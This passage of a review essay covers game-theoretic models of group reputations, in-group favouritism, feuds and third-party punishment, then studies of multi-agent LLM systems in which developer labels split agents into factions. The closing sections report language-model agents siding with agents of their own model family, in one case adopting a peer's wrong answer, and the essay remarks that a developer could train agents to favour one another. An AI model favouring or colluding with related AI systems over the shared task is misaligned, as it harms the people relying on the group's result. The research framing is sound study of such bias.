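Agents that have switched to group records may not return to individual ones as soon as the payoff deducted for using individual records falls again. Among discriminators with public records, there is a range of deductions within which a population keeps using whichever type of record it already relies on. Agents that start with group records still use them about 85% of the time when the deduction has fallen to 0.35, then switch abruptly to individual records as it falls further.

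Group records are less damaging in one recent study, which groups agents by strategy. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which almost everyone follows the same strategy. A rare agent with another strategy judges a partner by the majority's average reputation with probability ν, and otherwise by the partner's own reputation. At b = 1.5 and c = 1, the number of stable cooperative combinations of rule and strategy rose from 25 at ν = 0 to 44 at ν = 0.2 and 60 at ν = 1, and the original 25 all remained stable.

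This is consistent with Kawakatsu and colleagues' result. The majority in this model always uses individual reputations, so a free-rider still loses help for its own actions. Only the challengers rely on the average, which probably makes them worse at judging partners and so less able to compete. Wei and colleagues point out that their kind of stereotyping protects cooperators against other cooperative strategies but does not make them better at resisting free-riders. The population also has no groups that could refuse to help each other.

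### Judging a group by one's own experience

An agent can form an opinion of a group without any shared record, from how the group's members have treated it. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, call this group reciprocity. If k of the n members that an agent deals with helped it in the last round, it helps any one of them in the next round with probability

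s × k/n + r₀,

where r₀ is its willingness to help when nobody helped it, and s measures how strongly it responds to help. With s = 1 and r₀ = 0 the rule works like tit-for-tat towards a whole group. In a group of ten, one member's refusal then lowers each member's chance of help by a tenth, just as the cost of a refusal fell on all ten red agents in the example.

In Stewart and Raihani's model, agents copy successful strategies, mostly within their own group, and the population moves back and forth between cooperation and refusal. When n, the number of people in a group, is large, cooperation's resistance to invasion is roughly proportional to (b/c − 1)/n², so doubling n cuts it to about a quarter. With ten groups, agents helped members of other groups more often than not if they dealt with up to about 50 members of each group at b/c = 20, or up to about 10 at b/c = 5. These limits are about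 twice as high as the rule b/n > c gives. However, that rule assumes a single later act of help, while the agents in this model meet repeatedly.

A group in this model means the members an agent deals with, so a nation of millions could count as a small group for someone who knows eight of its citizens. This makes the limits less severe than they look. But cooperation between groups fell when agents relied on everyone's average experience of a group instead of their own, so pooling information about a group does not make up for the lack of information about its members.

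Stewart and Raihani also let agents choose how many others to remember as individuals, which takes more memory than remembering a group. When using memory carried almost no penalty, agents treated nearly everybody as an individual. As the penalty rose, they remembered fewer individuals and sorted the rest into fewer, larger groups. When the penalty was very high, they judged everyone by broad categories, and cooperation between groups broke down.

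The number of categories matters most after a sudden change. Stewart and Raihani cut the benefit of help from five times the cost to two and a half times, while agents kept the groupings that had suited the better conditions. At intermediate memory costs, agents that had mostly helped other groups then mostly refused them. The benefit in this model is the same within and between groups, so the shift came from the coarse categories, not from a new conflict of interest.

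### Records that stay within a group

Even detailed individual records can lead to favouritism if groups do not share them. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models a population of agents that ignore group tags and help only partners in good standing. Each group has an observer who watches every donor in the population and keeps a record that only that group can read. All observers judge by the same rule and make independent mistakes with probability μ.

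The results below are for two groups, where half of all meetings are between members of the same group and observers make mistakes 1% of the time.

| Judging rule | Help for the in-group | Help for the out-group | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | never |
| Simple standing | 99% | 97% | b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | b/c is above 1.5 |

Under stern judging, agents help outsiders only half the time, although none of them pays attention to group membership. This happens because the two groups' records of who is good drift apart. Suppose a red donor refuses a recipient that the red record lists as bad. Blue observers approve if the blue record also lists the recipient as bad, but they give the donor a bad mark if it lists the recipient as good. The same applies when a red donor helps a recipient that the red record lists as good, so blue observers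 approve of a red donor exactly when the two groups agree about the recipient.

When the groups disagree about one agent, they then disagree about the next agent that deals with it. Each new mistake can start another chain of disagreements, and the chains continue until the groups disagree about an outsider as often as they agree. The error rate affects how long this takes but hardly changes the final level of disagreement. The 2% error rate that barely mattered when everybody used a common record can therefore halve the help between groups when there are two records.

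Simple standing avoids this because helping always earns a good reputation. A disagreement does harm only when a donor refuses to help someone whom the other group considers good, and such refusals are rare when most agents are in good standing. The donor regains its good standing in every group the next time it helps anyone.

Under simple standing, the generous rule, unconditional universal cooperators can invade when b/c exceeds 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the share of meetings within the group. They never refuse someone by mistake, so they have a slightly better reputation in other groups. At b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.5, their advantage is about 0.01 points a round, so they would replace the reciprocators very slowly. At first the population would become more cooperative. Nakamura and Masuda did not examine what happens after that, but free-riders could more easily exploit a population with many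 unconditional helpers.

For stern judging, the minimum value of b/c depends on the number of groups as well as on θ. At θ = 0.5, it is 1.5 with two groups and about 1.9 with ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of groups grows. With very many groups, the condition becomes b × θ > c, which is Masuda's condition for group reputations. In both cases, outsiders' opinions of an agent no longer depend on what it did, so only its own group can hold it to account.

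Groups may also use different rules to judge reputations. Nakamura and Masuda modelled populations in which some groups used stern judging and the others simple standing. At b/c = 2, members of the stern-judging groups earned more, however many such groups there were. At b/c = 6, they earned more only when enough groups already used stern judging, and otherwise members of the simple-standing groups did. If groups adopt whichever rule earns their members the most, low benefits would therefore lead a population towards stern judging, which halves help between groups.

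Kawakatsu and colleagues compared records that individuals keep to themselves, records shared within a group and records shared by everyone. In populations made up only of discriminators, agents cooperated most when they relied on whichever kind of record was most widely shared. If records about individuals stayed within groups and records about groups were public, agents cooperated more by using only the records about groups, because everyone agreed on them. Favouritism appeared only when agents shared records within their group and not beyond it.

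Agents that use only group records cannot keep out free-riders, although the result seems to favor public group reputations over private individual ones. A public record of individuals avoids the problems of both, if agents can consult it easily.

### When agents start to discount outsiders' reputations

In the models so far, reputation records may be crude or confined to one group, but agents take them at face value. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018), agents can evolve a prejudice that makes them mark down outsiders' reputations. The model has 100 agents in five equal sub-populations, each with a fixed trait. An agent also has a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which other agents can copy. Its in-group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its prejudice level.

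Agents mostly evolve to help partners whose reputation is at least as good as their own, but prejudiced agents discount the reputations of outsiders. Reputations run from −5 to +5. An agent with a prejudice of 0.5 counts an outsider's reputation of 4 as 2, and one with a prejudice of 1 counts every outsider's reputation as 0, so it refuses to help any outsider if its own reputation is positive. Each agent has a universal reputation, which ignores prejudice, and an in-group reputation, which reflects its own group's opinion of it. The group excuses a refusal to help an outsider if the outsider's discounted reputation is worse than the refuser's.

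When all the agents' traits could evolve, agents came to deal with and copy mainly members of their own group, and prejudice was widespread within 10,000 generations. Agents cooperated throughout, but mostly with insiders. An unprejudiced agent does worse once many others are prejudiced, because it helps outsiders who will not help it.

Whitaker and colleagues then fixed the share of meetings within the group, and prejudice stayed rare only when this share was below about 20%. The inequality r × b > c gives a similar limit of 30%. The cost of helping was 70% of the benefit in these simulations, so r has to exceed 0.7. A prejudiced agent's own group excuses its refusals, so the agent can lose help only in meetings with outsiders, which must therefore make up more than 70% of all meetings.

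That condition is demanding because unprejudiced agents need contact between groups to be roughly as frequent as in a fully mixed population. With 100 agents in five equal groups, an agent would meet a member of its own group about 19% of the time by chance. Whitaker and colleagues note that prejudice is lower when the cost of helping is lower, so the requirement would be milder at b = 3 and c = 1.

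Contact with outsiders favours universal cooperation in Whitaker and colleagues' model but undermines it in Masuda's. The results differ because of who remembers what an individual did to an outsider. In Whitaker and colleagues' model, outsiders know an agent's personal reputation and can refuse it help. Masuda's outsiders know only the agent's group, so only insiders can refuse an agent help because of how it treated outsiders.

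Prejudice depended on whom agents copied as well as whom they had contact with. It was lower on average when agents learned from the whole population, because they could then copy successful unprejudiced agents in other groups. Even then, it varied widely, and outbreaks of strong prejudice occurred. Prejudice also differed widely among settings that all produced a cooperation rate of about 70%.

| Meetings within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
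|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

Established prejudice is hard to remove. Whitaker and colleagues started some runs with fully prejudiced agents and let new prejudice levels arise only by mutation. Prejudice declined only if nine in ten meetings were with outsiders, and it declined further with more sub-populations. An unprejudiced agent gains from meeting unprejudiced outsiders, who are more likely to exist when the few unprejudiced mutants are spread over several sub-populations.

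When half of all meetings and half of all copying took place within groups, a population split 90 to 10 became much more prejudiced than one split evenly. A successful prejudiced agent makes up a larger share of a small group, so other members copy it sooner, and copying between groups then spreads the prejudice to the majority. The model had only ten runs of 100 agents at each setting, which is few for a process that begins with single mutations in a group of ten.

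## Punishment by one's own group and by third parties

In reputation models, an agent that refuses to help loses something only because its next partner checks its record and refuses to help it. In more organised forms of punishment, the victim's whole group may retaliate, the offender's own group may discipline it, or a bystander may step in. These forms require different information and differ considerably in what happens after a mistake.

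### Feuds and in-group policing

Political scientists have described two ways members of different ethnic groups can come to cooperate. In a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a dispute between two individuals to grow quickly into a feud between their groups, and fear of a feud deters them from cheating. Under in-group policing, people overlook offences by members of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the offender. Both patterns seem to occur between real ethnic groups.

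A version of the donation game shows what each kind of punishment requires. Suppose there are two groups. In every round, each agent meets one partner, who belongs to its own group with probability θ, and both decide whether to help. Helping takes c = 1 point from the helper and gives the partner b = 3 points. Agents know how each member of their own group has behaved, but they cannot tell one outsider from another. After each round the game continues with a probability of 90%, so a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and one in the round after that is worth 0.81.

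An agent that refuses an outsider saves 1 point. If its group finds out, the members stop dealing with it for two rounds. An agent that would have met an insider in both rounds loses b − c = 2 points each time, which comes to 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42 points. Refusal therefore stops paying when the group detects more than 1/3.42, or about 29%, of offences. For a punishment of T rounds, with a detection probability d and δ = 0.9, the condition is

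d × θ × (b − c) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) > c.

| Length of punishment | Detection needed if every meeting is with an insider | Detection needed if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 56% | impossible |
| 2 rounds | 29% | 58% |
| 5 rounds | 14% | 27% |
| Permanent | 6% | 11% |

In-group policing thus depends on frequent interaction within the group. Masuda's condition for group reputations, b × r_in > c, arises because, in that model too, only insiders withhold help from a member that has wronged an outsider.

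A feud punishes an offender through the loss of dealings with outsiders. In the formula, 1 − θ replaces θ, and d becomes the probability that the offence starts a feud. If 80% of meetings are within the group, a permanent feud loses the offender 0.2 × 2 × 9 = 3.6 points, more than the 1 point it saved by offending. If 95% are, it loses only 0.9 points, so feuds cannot protect groups that seldom meet.

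Feuds and in-group policing also require different information. To take part in a feud, an agent only has to see tags and hear that somebody has committed an offence. In-group policing requires someone in the offender's group to know which member did it. The victim cannot identify the offender because outsiders all look alike to it, so the group has to rely on witnesses or on what its members know about one another.

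### One mistake in a hundred

In the example of the ten red agents, the group record usually missed the offender. A feud doesn't have this weakness, because a single offence is enough to start it, but a single accident can also start one.

If two groups of 50 agents are paired up each round and a fifth of all meetings are between groups, ten pairs of agents from different groups make 20 decisions per round about whether to help. If each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, all 20 go right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The first accidental offence therefore comes after five or six rounds on average, and if feuds are permanent, it ends cooperation between the groups.

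Accidents also weaken the threat, because an agent that expects a feud to break out within a few rounds anyway has less to lose by starting one. With these numbers, the expected loss falls from 3.6 points to about 1.1, barely more than the one point the agent saves by refusing. Shorter feuds would let cooperation recover, but they would not deter refusal.

Under in-group policing, the same accidents do little harm. On average, about 0.2 agents per round refuse an outsider by mistake. If their group always detects this and punishes them for two rounds, about 0.4 agents out of 100 are being punished at any time, and the others behave as before.

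The relative size of the groups also matters. In the table, 10 of 100 agents belong to a minority and everyone meets everyone. The table gives the lowest probability of detection, or of starting a feud, at which permanent punishment deters refusal.

| | Minority member | Majority member |
|---|---|---|
| Its own group punishes it | 61% | 6% |
| The groups feud | 6% | 55% |

A minority member has few dealings within its own group, so the group's threat to exclude it is weak, but a feud with the majority would take away most of its partners. The reverse holds for a majority member, so feuds between groups of unequal size mainly discipline the smaller one. Real minorities often deal mostly with one another, which would make their in-group policing stronger than this calculation suggests.

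### Why a group would discipline its own members

Refusing to cooperate with an outsider does no direct harm to the refuser's own group, so the group needs some other reason to punish it. One could be to keep the outsiders cooperating. In the example above, dealings between the groups earn each agent an average of 0.4 points a round, or 20 points a round for a group of 50. If the group refuses to cooperate with one offender for two rounds, the offender and the members who would have met it lose at most 8 points in total. The group therefore gains by punishing offenders if the other group would otherwise stop cooperating.

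An individual member may still prefer to let the offender off, because when two insiders refuse to help each other, both lose 2 points. One remedy is to make the offender keep helping while its group refuses to help it. The members who punish it then save 1 point each time, so they gain by punishing. The offender loses 3 points a round instead of 2, and the detection rate needed for a two-round punishment falls from 29% to about 20%. The offender also does better to accept this treatment, provided that refusing to help restarts the punishment. Helping in the first round uses up 1 point but brings full cooperation back a round earlier, which is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 points.

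Groups will not necessarily treat refusing to help outsiders as an offence. In Masuda's search, far more combinations of rules sustained a group that approved of such refusals than one that condemned them. Rivalry makes policing even harder, because in Efferson and colleagues' model a group is more likely to replace its rival if it withholds help from it.

### Third parties who protect their own group

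An outside enforcer that treats groups alike avoids the problem of a group having to judge its own members. Experiments on third-party punishment test whether people are this impartial. Usually, one person divides money between themselves and another person, and an observer can then pay to reduce the divider's share.

*Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a 2017 review, reports that in games played in 15 small-scale societies, some observers in every society punished unfair divisions of a sum, and they punished less as the offer rose from nothing to half. People were more generous when an observer could punish them. But people are generally more eager to retaliate for harm to themselves than to punish the mistreatment of others, so third parties are probably weaker enforcers than victims. Field observations also suggest that people punish on behalf of strangers less often in everyday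 life than in these games.

A team led by the economist Ernst Fehr added group membership, as the radio programme Science Update reported. The team worked in Papua New Guinea with two indigenous groups, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. Player A received 10 kina and could pass any part of it to player B, who had nothing. Player C received 5 kina and could spend 0, 1 or 2 on punishing A, who lost 3 kina for each one C spent. Before learning how much A had passed on, C stated how much to spend for each of the 11 possible amounts. The players were anonymous, but they knew which group the other two belonged to, and the team varied which of the three came from the same group.

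Observers protected victims in their own group much more than victims in the other group, whichever group the offender belonged to. Dividers expected observers from their own group to be lenient, and they kept more for themselves when they had such an observer.

The team used the link between what dividers gave and the punishment they expected to estimate how much dividers would have given without the threat of punishment. This voluntary part made up 57% of the average transfer when A and B came from the same group and 20% when they came from different groups. Transfers to outsiders thus depended mostly on the threat of punishment, yet observers from the divider's group protected outsiders the least of all victims.

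Fehr thinks the bias probably carries over to modern societies. The experiment involved two small groups, a single decision and no chance of meeting again. It also leaves out a reason to punish one's own group more. Someone who wants an offender to behave better in future gains most by punishing members of their own group, whom they will meet again.

Biased observers can still produce even-handed enforcement if they come from both groups. Suppose that observers punish 80% of refusals to help when the victim belongs to their own group and 20% when it does not, and that punishment takes 3 points from the offender. Refusal saves 1 point, so observers must punish more than a third of refusals to deter it. If half of the observers come from the victim's group, they punish 50% of refusals, and agents help outsiders. If only a tenth do, they punish 26%, and agents refuse. These same observers punish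 74% of an agent's refusals to help its own group, so agents behave ethnocentrically even though observers from both groups have the same bias. Deterring refusals to help outsiders requires more than about 22% of observers to come from the victim's group, so segregation weakens enforcement by lowering that share, as well as reducing contact between groups.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing is a kind of help, because the punisher gives up some of its own payoff and everyone who later meets a better-behaved offender benefits. *More altruistic punishment in larger societies* calls this a second-order collective-action problem, since those who benefit without punishing do better than those who punish.

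De, Nau and Gelfand (2016), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, describe how cooperation breaks down when some agents contribute but leave punishment to others. In their example, agents decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, and a randomly chosen participant may then give up some of its own payoff to reduce a free-rider's payoff by a larger amount. Agents that contribute but never punish earn slightly more than agents that do both, so punishers gradually disappear. Once few punishers are left, free-riders again earn more than contributors, and contributors disappear too.

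Punishment survives in a later version of the model because others know who punishes. Before deciding whether to contribute, an agent sometimes learns whether the individual that will observe it punishes free-riders. Some strategies are opportunistic: they contribute if they know they would otherwise be punished and free-ride if they know they would not. Agents may also punish contributors, or everybody. From 16 possible strategies, populations came to consist mostly of opportunistic contributors that punish only free-riders. Punishing still lowers an agent's payoff, but it now also brings a benefit, since agents that know a punisher's reputation behave better towards it.

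People who punish may also gain trust. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses language-model agents to re-create a human experiment in which participants entrusted more money to those who had paid to punish a selfish act towards somebody else. The agents reproduced individual differences in punishment only after the researchers gave them distinct personas. They also punished at a substantial rate in private, where punishing could not improve their reputation. The paper interprets this as a strong motivation to enforce fairness, but a language model might be repeating how people in its training text describe such situations.

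*Statistical physics of human cooperation* adds that people punish less on behalf of others when they can show their trustworthiness more directly, by sharing. This supports the idea that punishment is partly a signal of trustworthiness. It also suggests that people would be most likely to punish wrongs against outsiders where outsiders' trust is worth having. Someone who deals only with their own group might gain more trust by defending a fellow member against an outsider's complaint.

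Agents sometimes punish others who have committed no offence. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares populations of agents that learn by trial and error. Early in training, agents that punished only for harm to themselves punished most often and had the smallest share of just punishment. Agents that punished on behalf of others had the highest ratio of just to unjust punishment until about the 210th episode, and ended up more cooperative, but they never completely stopped punishing unjustly. With several groups, unjust punishment could do more damage, because a victim's group might treat it as a new offence.

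### Close ties, mobility and enforcement

De, Nau and Gelfand also describe a model of third-party punishment that two of them had built with Patrick Roos and Ryan Carr. It places 1,000 agents on a network in which most links are local and a few connect distant agents. Two linked agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an uninvolved agent observes each of them and may give up 1 unit of its own payoff to take 3 from that player. An agent's strategy is to always contribute, never contribute, or look at how its neighbours punish and choose whichever option would give it the higher payoff. After each round, an agent may copy a random neighbour, with 62% probability if that neighbour is one unit ahead and 50% if their payoffs are equal, so an agent that gains nothing by punishing is less likely to be copied.

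The simulations varied tie strength and mobility. An agent with d neighbours has a tie of strength 1/d to each of them, so agents with few neighbours have strong ties. Mobility is the probability that an agent swaps places with a random agent at the beginning of a generation. In averages over 100 runs of 5,000 generations, agents that punished only free-riders became common when ties were strong and mobility was low.

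Strong ties help because each punisher then makes up a large share of the agents around each of its neighbours. An agent loses at most 1 unit by contributing and 3 by being punished, so an opportunist contributes if more than a third of its potential observers punish free-riders, and often with fewer. Two punishers among four neighbours are enough, whereas an agent with twenty neighbours may need seven. Low mobility helps because a cluster of punishers recovers its losses from neighbours that have learned to contribute, so punishment in this model is not altruistic in the end. If a punisher moves away, its replacement benefits from their contributions instead.

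*Crime and punishment*, a University of Maryland article about the study, gives the example of a shopper who sees someone pocket a pair of leather gloves. The model predicts that the shopper is more likely to tell the manager in a local store where they know the owners than in a store in a city far from home.

This conflicts with using mobility to reduce favouritism. In De and colleagues' grid model, described earlier, a little random movement allowed reciprocators that judge individuals to replace agents that judge groups. But movement also removes the conditions under which bystanders start to punish. A designer or society that increases mobility might therefore get more individual judgement but less enforcement.

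The mobility figures in the two models are not comparable, since agents in one move to empty squares and agents in the other swap places. In the punishment model, stable neighbourhoods produce bystanders who punish free-riders, but the agents have no tags, so the model does not show whom the bystanders would protect. On a grid where neighbours are mostly relatives of one colour, a cluster of punishers might enforce help within the group and ignore refusals to help outsiders, as many of Fehr's observers did.

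Experimental evidence on people points the same way, but weakly. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* (2022) reports that participants paid less to punish a partner the more freely they thought others around them could form new relationships. The standardised effect was small, at −0.14 among all 487 participants and −0.20 among the 238 whose partner had let them down. These results concern people punishing someone who wronged them, and are based on participants' beliefs about mobility rather than on actual moves.

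Other ways of moving might not harm punishers. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), punishers choose between staying to punish free-riders and leaving. When punishing greatly reduced their own payoff, punishers survived best if they were moderately likely to leave. These agents move away from free-riders, as the helpers in Wu and colleagues' model move away from refusers, whereas agents that swap places at random may lose good neighbours as easily as bad ones.

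Rewards can also replace punishment where people move freely. In Gross and colleagues' experiment on free choice of partners, participants had 84% lower odds of rewarding a free-rider than a contributor, whatever their opportunities for contact. Participants who could choose their partners had 78% lower odds of rewarding a payment into the group's own fund than those who could reward only their own group, and correspondingly higher odds of rewarding a payment into the common fund. Free movement strengthened enforcement of universal cooperation in this experiment. A bystander who punishes must stay put to recover what it spent, but a partner who rewards can do so at a single meeting if it knows what the other has done.

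### Punishment from a common fund

Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and one way to address this is to punish those who fail to punish. People do this to some extent. Students in India and the United Kingdom who watched a Prisoner's Dilemma punished defectors most severely, but they also punished fellow observers who had let a defector off. This also lowers the punisher's payoff, so someone must still be willing to do it.

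A common fund punishes offenders on everyone's behalf, using fees that each agent pays in advance. With individual punishment, agents that would never punish are hard to identify while everyone behaves well, because there is nobody to punish. With a fund, the fee is due whether or not there has been an offence, so anyone who does not pay can be identified immediately.

Suppose 100 agents each pay 0.1 points a round into a fund. This raises 10 points, enough for ten acts of punishment at 1 point each. If the fund also takes 3 points from anyone it catches not paying, it needs to catch only one non-payer in thirty to make paying worthwhile. But the fund uses up 10 points a round even when nobody offends, while individual punishers dealing with one offence a round would spend only 1 point between them. In the two-group example, cooperation between the groups earns each agent 0.4 points a round,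 so an agent would still be better off after a fee of 0.1 but not after a fee above 0.4.

A fund also means that any bias in punishment comes from whoever runs it instead of from many observers. Suppose that red agents run the fund and punish blue agents for refusing to cooperate with red ones, but don't punish anyone for refusing to cooperate with blue agents. The table gives the payoffs from a meeting between a red and a blue agent, before the fee, if agents cooperate only when they would be punished for refusing.

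| Enforcement | Red agent earns | Blue agent earns | Share of acts that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral fund | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Fund run by red agents for themselves | 3 | −1 | 50% |

The biased fund makes blue agents cooperate unconditionally with everyone and leaves them worse off than they would be without enforcement. The overall rate of cooperation between the groups still rises from zero to one half, and the total payoff rises from 0 to 2 points per meeting.

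Blue agents would gain by leaving such a fund, so if they could leave easily, red agents would have to treat them better to keep their help. Mobility therefore limits this kind of capture, although it also weakens punishment by neighbours. A fund could in principle tolerate more movement than individual punishers can, because it does not need to recover its expenses from the same few neighbours, but it must still be able to identify agents after they move.

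## Hiding the developer label from AI agents

Anyone who enforces cooperation has to tell agents apart, but the information that identifies agents also lets them favour their own kind. When AI agents work together, the system's designers decide how much of this information the agents see. An origin label identifies an agent's developer or model family. Other agents may see it in names, instructions or message headers, even if nobody meant it to influence them.

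In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) varied only what agents knew about each other's origin. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models. In each round, every agent voted, then sent its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice.

In Leader Election, the group succeeds if one candidate receives at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove each other, and each removal takes the votes of about two thirds of the remaining agents. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest original family in time. Agents in both games succeed or fail together, and an agent saves nothing by voting against an outsider, whereas in the donation game it saves c by refusing one.

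A third task used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Agents discussed a question and elected a representative, whose answer became the group's.

Agents saw no family labels, everyone's true family, or shuffled labels that gave every agent a false family. In further runs of the two games, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. Agents always had individual numbers, so they could tell who had sent a message even when the labels were hidden.

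### Measuring factions

The researchers looked for factions in the record of votes and messages, in four steps:

1. For each pair of agents, they took the rounds in which the first sent its vote to the second, and calculated how often the second cast the same vote in the next round.
2. They divided the average rate for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels. A ratio above 1 means that agents follow their own label more.
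3. An algorithm that does not see the labels sorted the agents into clusters, according to how many votes they had matched.
4. A score compared the clusters with the labels. It is about 0 if they match no better than chance and 1 if they coincide.

A setting counted as factional only if, over 50 runs, it passed two statistical tests on the ratio and two on the score. A pair that never exchanged a message counts as zero, so the ratio rises when agents avoid writing to outsiders as well as when they ignore outsiders' votes. In Leader Election with 12 agents in equal families, the ratio was 1.16 without labels and 1.74 with true labels.

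The table gives the range of the cluster score across group sizes and family proportions.

| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | – |

In the two games, agents split into factions in all 24 settings with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. When the names were shuffled, the factions followed the announced names. These factions also matched the true families in only two settings, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, if every agent gets a false name, all members of one family must get the same one, so the groupings by announced name and by true family overlap.

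The agents also split along colour labels, so the effect doesn't depend on the reputations of names like Qwen or GPT. Removing Gemma from the groups, or running all the models with the same sampling settings, left the pattern unchanged. In the grid simulations, selection works against agents that rely on a misleading tag, but language models undergo no such selection during a game, so a false label can keep misleading them.

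### Whose votes agents adopt

Agents might also sort themselves by recognising a familiar writing style. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from their own family. This difference was similarly small with and without labels, and it followed the true families when labels were false.

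They then calculated the probability each model gave to a peer's vote as its own next vote. Without labels, this probability barely depended on whether the peer came from the same family. With labels, it was higher for peers that shared the model's label, even when the label was false.

Agents also had little independent information for correcting a false label. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to, those without a label named the right one in 35% of answers. Models given a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and gave their true family in 11%.

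### What labels did to results

Across the two games, true labels raised the number of rounds by an average of 30% and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models generate) by 55%. The success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where groups nearly always failed even without labels.

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | With shuffled names | With true names |
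|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% |

The voting thresholds probably explain why Exclusion suffered most. With four families of three agents, the first removal needs eight votes. If the target's two relatives refuse to vote against it, eight of the other nine agents must agree, so the removal fails if two of them vote differently. The group has to keep removing agents until only three are left, and even without labels this took about 17 of its 20 rounds.

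On GPQA-Diamond, groups with true labels gave fewer correct answers than groups without labels, and scored only two or three points higher than groups with shuffled labels. This happened even though agents could have used the true labels to find the model family that answers best. In one run, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that "Qwen models are usually reliable". One round later, the first agent had adopted the wrong answer. The group elected the other Qwen agent and got the question wrong.

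### When agents think the other side is human

In another experiment, a label reduced favouritism. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 gpt-4o-mini agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Low-numbered columns favoured the first recipient, high-numbered ones favoured the second, and column 7 was about even. The three tables used differed in how much one recipient lost when the other gained.

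When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents chose columns between 6.5 and 6.9 on average. When the first recipient was from the agent's own group and the second was an outsider, the averages fell to 4.7, 4.2 and 2.8. The bias disappeared when the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human, although no people took part, and the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0. Once the researchers weakened the agents' belief that the others were human, the bias came back, with averages as low as 2.2 for one table.

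The evidence comes from one small model. Each agent's profile also described it as a pupil at a boarding school, so the agents may have been playing partisan schoolchildren. The task copies well-known psychology experiments that were probably in the model's training data.

Even so, the result suggests that designers should keep some identity information visible. Agents seem to treat a counterpart evenly when they are told it is human, and a system that hid this along with the developer might lose that protection. Wang and colleagues propose keeping identity in protected fields, which the system checks at the start of each episode and restores if they have changed. A designer could hide the developer and still show a verified statement that a participant is human, though neither team tested this combination.

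### Recognition without a label

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only the capabilities of their peers that matter for the task. An orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and passes on messages, would record each agent's provider for use in choosing suitable agents, tracing faults and holding providers responsible.

Their experiments support hiding the label but did not test the rest of the proposal, because the unlabelled agents saw no capability descriptions. Since colours were enough to divide agents, a description that several agents share, such as "can run code", might become a new tag.

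Agents may also recognise each other without labels. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had models from four commercial families analyse political statements under the same instructions, with their names removed. A small classifier trained on such texts identified the family with a score of 0.98 out of 1 on new statements, and about 440 training texts gave most of this performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, identified the family correctly 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40 labelled ones. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 39% with them.

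An agent can favour its own model family without being able to recognise all the others. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models identify their own family well, but most struggle to identify other families.

Agents that can recognise their relatives may not act on it, since Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions when the agents had no labels. But those agents wrote short messages and had no instructions to look for relatives. A developer that wanted its agents to favour one another could train a classifier like Dietrich's to recognise them. Dietrich concludes that fully hiding a model's identity would require paraphrasing its output as well as removing its name.

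Names can also reach agents through a channel the designer has overlooked. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which three AI advocates score political statements from −2 to +2, read each other's reasoning and revise their scores. The advocates saw model names both with this reasoning and with notes from a fact-checking model. Hiding only the names shown with the reasoning changed how far advocates moved towards each other's scores by less than 0.02 points, so a designer who tested only this would have concluded that names did not matter.

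Hiding the names in both places made agents follow each other less in groups of identical models, but more in a mixed group of Gemini, GPT and Claude. The study covers only 30 statements, and it measures conformity, which is not the same as favouritism. The results suggest that a remedy that works for one mix of models may have a different effect on another.

### What agents lose when labels are hidden

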